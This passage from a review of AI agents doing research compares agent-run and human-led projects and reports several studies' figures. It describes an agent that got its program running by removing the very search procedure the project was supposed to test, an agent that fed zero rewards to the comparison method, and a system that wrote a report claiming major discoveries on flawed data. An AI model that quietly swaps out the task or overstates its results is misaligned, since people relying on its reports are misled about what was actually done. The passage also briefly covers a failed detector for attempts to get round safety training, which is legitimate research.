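Their own study gave AI systems three practical problems and then had people work on the same problems with AI assistance. One problem was to predict which patients with inflammatory diseases would not respond to treatment. A system called Kosmos worked for about eight hours and wrote a polished report claiming several major discoveries. Kosmos had missed two of the most relevant datasets. It had also treated two nearly identical datasets as independent, so it did not really test whether a finding held up on new patients. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT-5.5 suggested sensible datasets but never downloaded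 them.

The researchers then assembled the data themselves, with AI help on the code. Their models scored 0.61 to 0.63 on patients from studies left out of training, where 0.5 is chance. When they gave the finished dataset to the AI systems, Kosmos scored 0.51 and Opus 4.8 about 0.45, so the systems faced obstacles beyond finding and preparing the data. These differences are uncertain because treatment outcomes were available for only 142 patients and even the human-led result is modest. On another of the three problems, predicting the properties of possible drugs, one AI system matched the human expert. Gulluoglu and colleagues gave the systems very short instructions and judged their own work against the results, so the comparison probably favours the people.

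Poor choice of data comes up in almost all of these studies. *The more you automate, the less you see* (2026) tested this directly by having an AI research system called Agent Laboratory choose from a list of datasets. Across 1,000 runs, more than 80% of its choices were among the first four on the list, however difficult they were. AI Scientist-v2 chose evenly among the datasets until the list included the best published results, and then it favoured the easier ones.

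### Four projects with older models

Agents that ran complete projects a year earlier had more basic problems. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, published in January 2026, Trehan and Chopra describe a system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro generated and planned research ideas while Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. They chose four ideas, consulting the authors of the papers behind the first three. Three of the four projects failed:

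| Project | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Teach game-playing agents to cooperate with strangers | Failed while running | The agent wrote a simplified skeleton and kept returning to an outdated software library |
| Plan ahead in an unpredictable environment | Failed at evaluation | The agent replaced the planning method with a simpler one, and the test was too easy to tell the methods apart |
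| Train a model of an environment on what matters in an image instead of on every pixel | Failed at evaluation | The existing method used for comparison learned almost nothing because the agent fed it rewards of zero |
| Detect attempts to get round a model's safety training | Accepted at a conference for AI-written papers | The detection method failed, and the agent studied why |

In the second project, training was so slow that the agent completed less than 1% of the steps in an hour. The agent treated the delay as a fault in the design and got its program to run by removing the search procedure that the project was supposed to test. This is the implementation gap that Zhu and colleagues described. No such failure appeared in the shadow evaluations half a year later, which suggests that agents had become much better at building what they set out to build. The comparison is loose, since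 the failed projects involved complicated new architectures and the shadow evaluations did not.

Like the TabPFN project, the successful project changed its question after its original idea failed. The idea was that a model would give inconsistent answers to a manipulative request, which a program could detect. The detector missed 85 to 98% of such requests, so the agent wrote about the failure instead. This time the negative result was useful because the agent found a cause, whereas the TabPFN agent had only a list of things that did not work. Well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words every time, and the detector treated this consistency as a sign that the request was harmless.

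People contributed more to this success than they did to the shadow evaluations. Trehan and Chopra chose the project because it looked easy to carry out, noticed faulty output that the system had missed, and toned down exaggerated claims. The conference accepted 48 of 254 submissions. The paper's human reviewer and two of its three AI reviewers rated it a borderline accept, and the third AI reviewer gave it the top score and found no significant weaknesses.

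### Testing the ideas with human researchers

When an agent's project fails, it is hard to tell whether the idea was bad or the agent carried it out badly. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* separates the two by having people carry out the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang took the ideas from an earlier study, where a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the model's proposals. Each participant received an idea from one of their preferred topics without knowing its source. The 43 who finished spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts, who also did not know the source, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

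| Measure (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The human ideas scored almost the same as before, except on the overall rating. The model's ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, and went from clearly ahead of the human ideas to slightly behind them.

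Differences in effort are unlikely to explain this. People spent less time on the model's ideas, 94 hours on average compared with 113, but reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and on how faithfully the project followed the idea. In six projects, the model had proposed an ambitious study with human raters and the researcher replaced it with automatic scoring. Leaving them out did not change the result.

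The reviews suggest a simpler explanation, which is that experts who rated only the ideas often assumed the method would work. Once there were results, almost every reviewer considered them, and many noticed missing comparisons or high costs that nobody had mentioned before. One of the model's ideas, for making chatbots more empathetic, worked barely better than simply asking for empathy. Ratings before and after execution were only weakly related, so experts were poor at predicting which ideas would succeed.

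The result counts against Zhu and colleagues' claim that execution is the main bottleneck, because competent people executed the ideas. But the model dates from 2024, and all the ideas were about prompting language models, so current systems may well propose better ideas in other fields.

The study also gives reason to be cautious about the praise in the shadow evaluations. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they were judging ideas that had not been properly tested, and such judgements proved unreliable in the study. Their praise is therefore weak evidence that the failure came from the later work. In the TabPFN project, Nguyen wrote that, in his own experience, the signals the agent tried do not work. The agent had tested them too hastily to justify its sweeping conclusion, but more careful experiments would not have made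 them work. The agent needed a better idea and still had four days to look for one.
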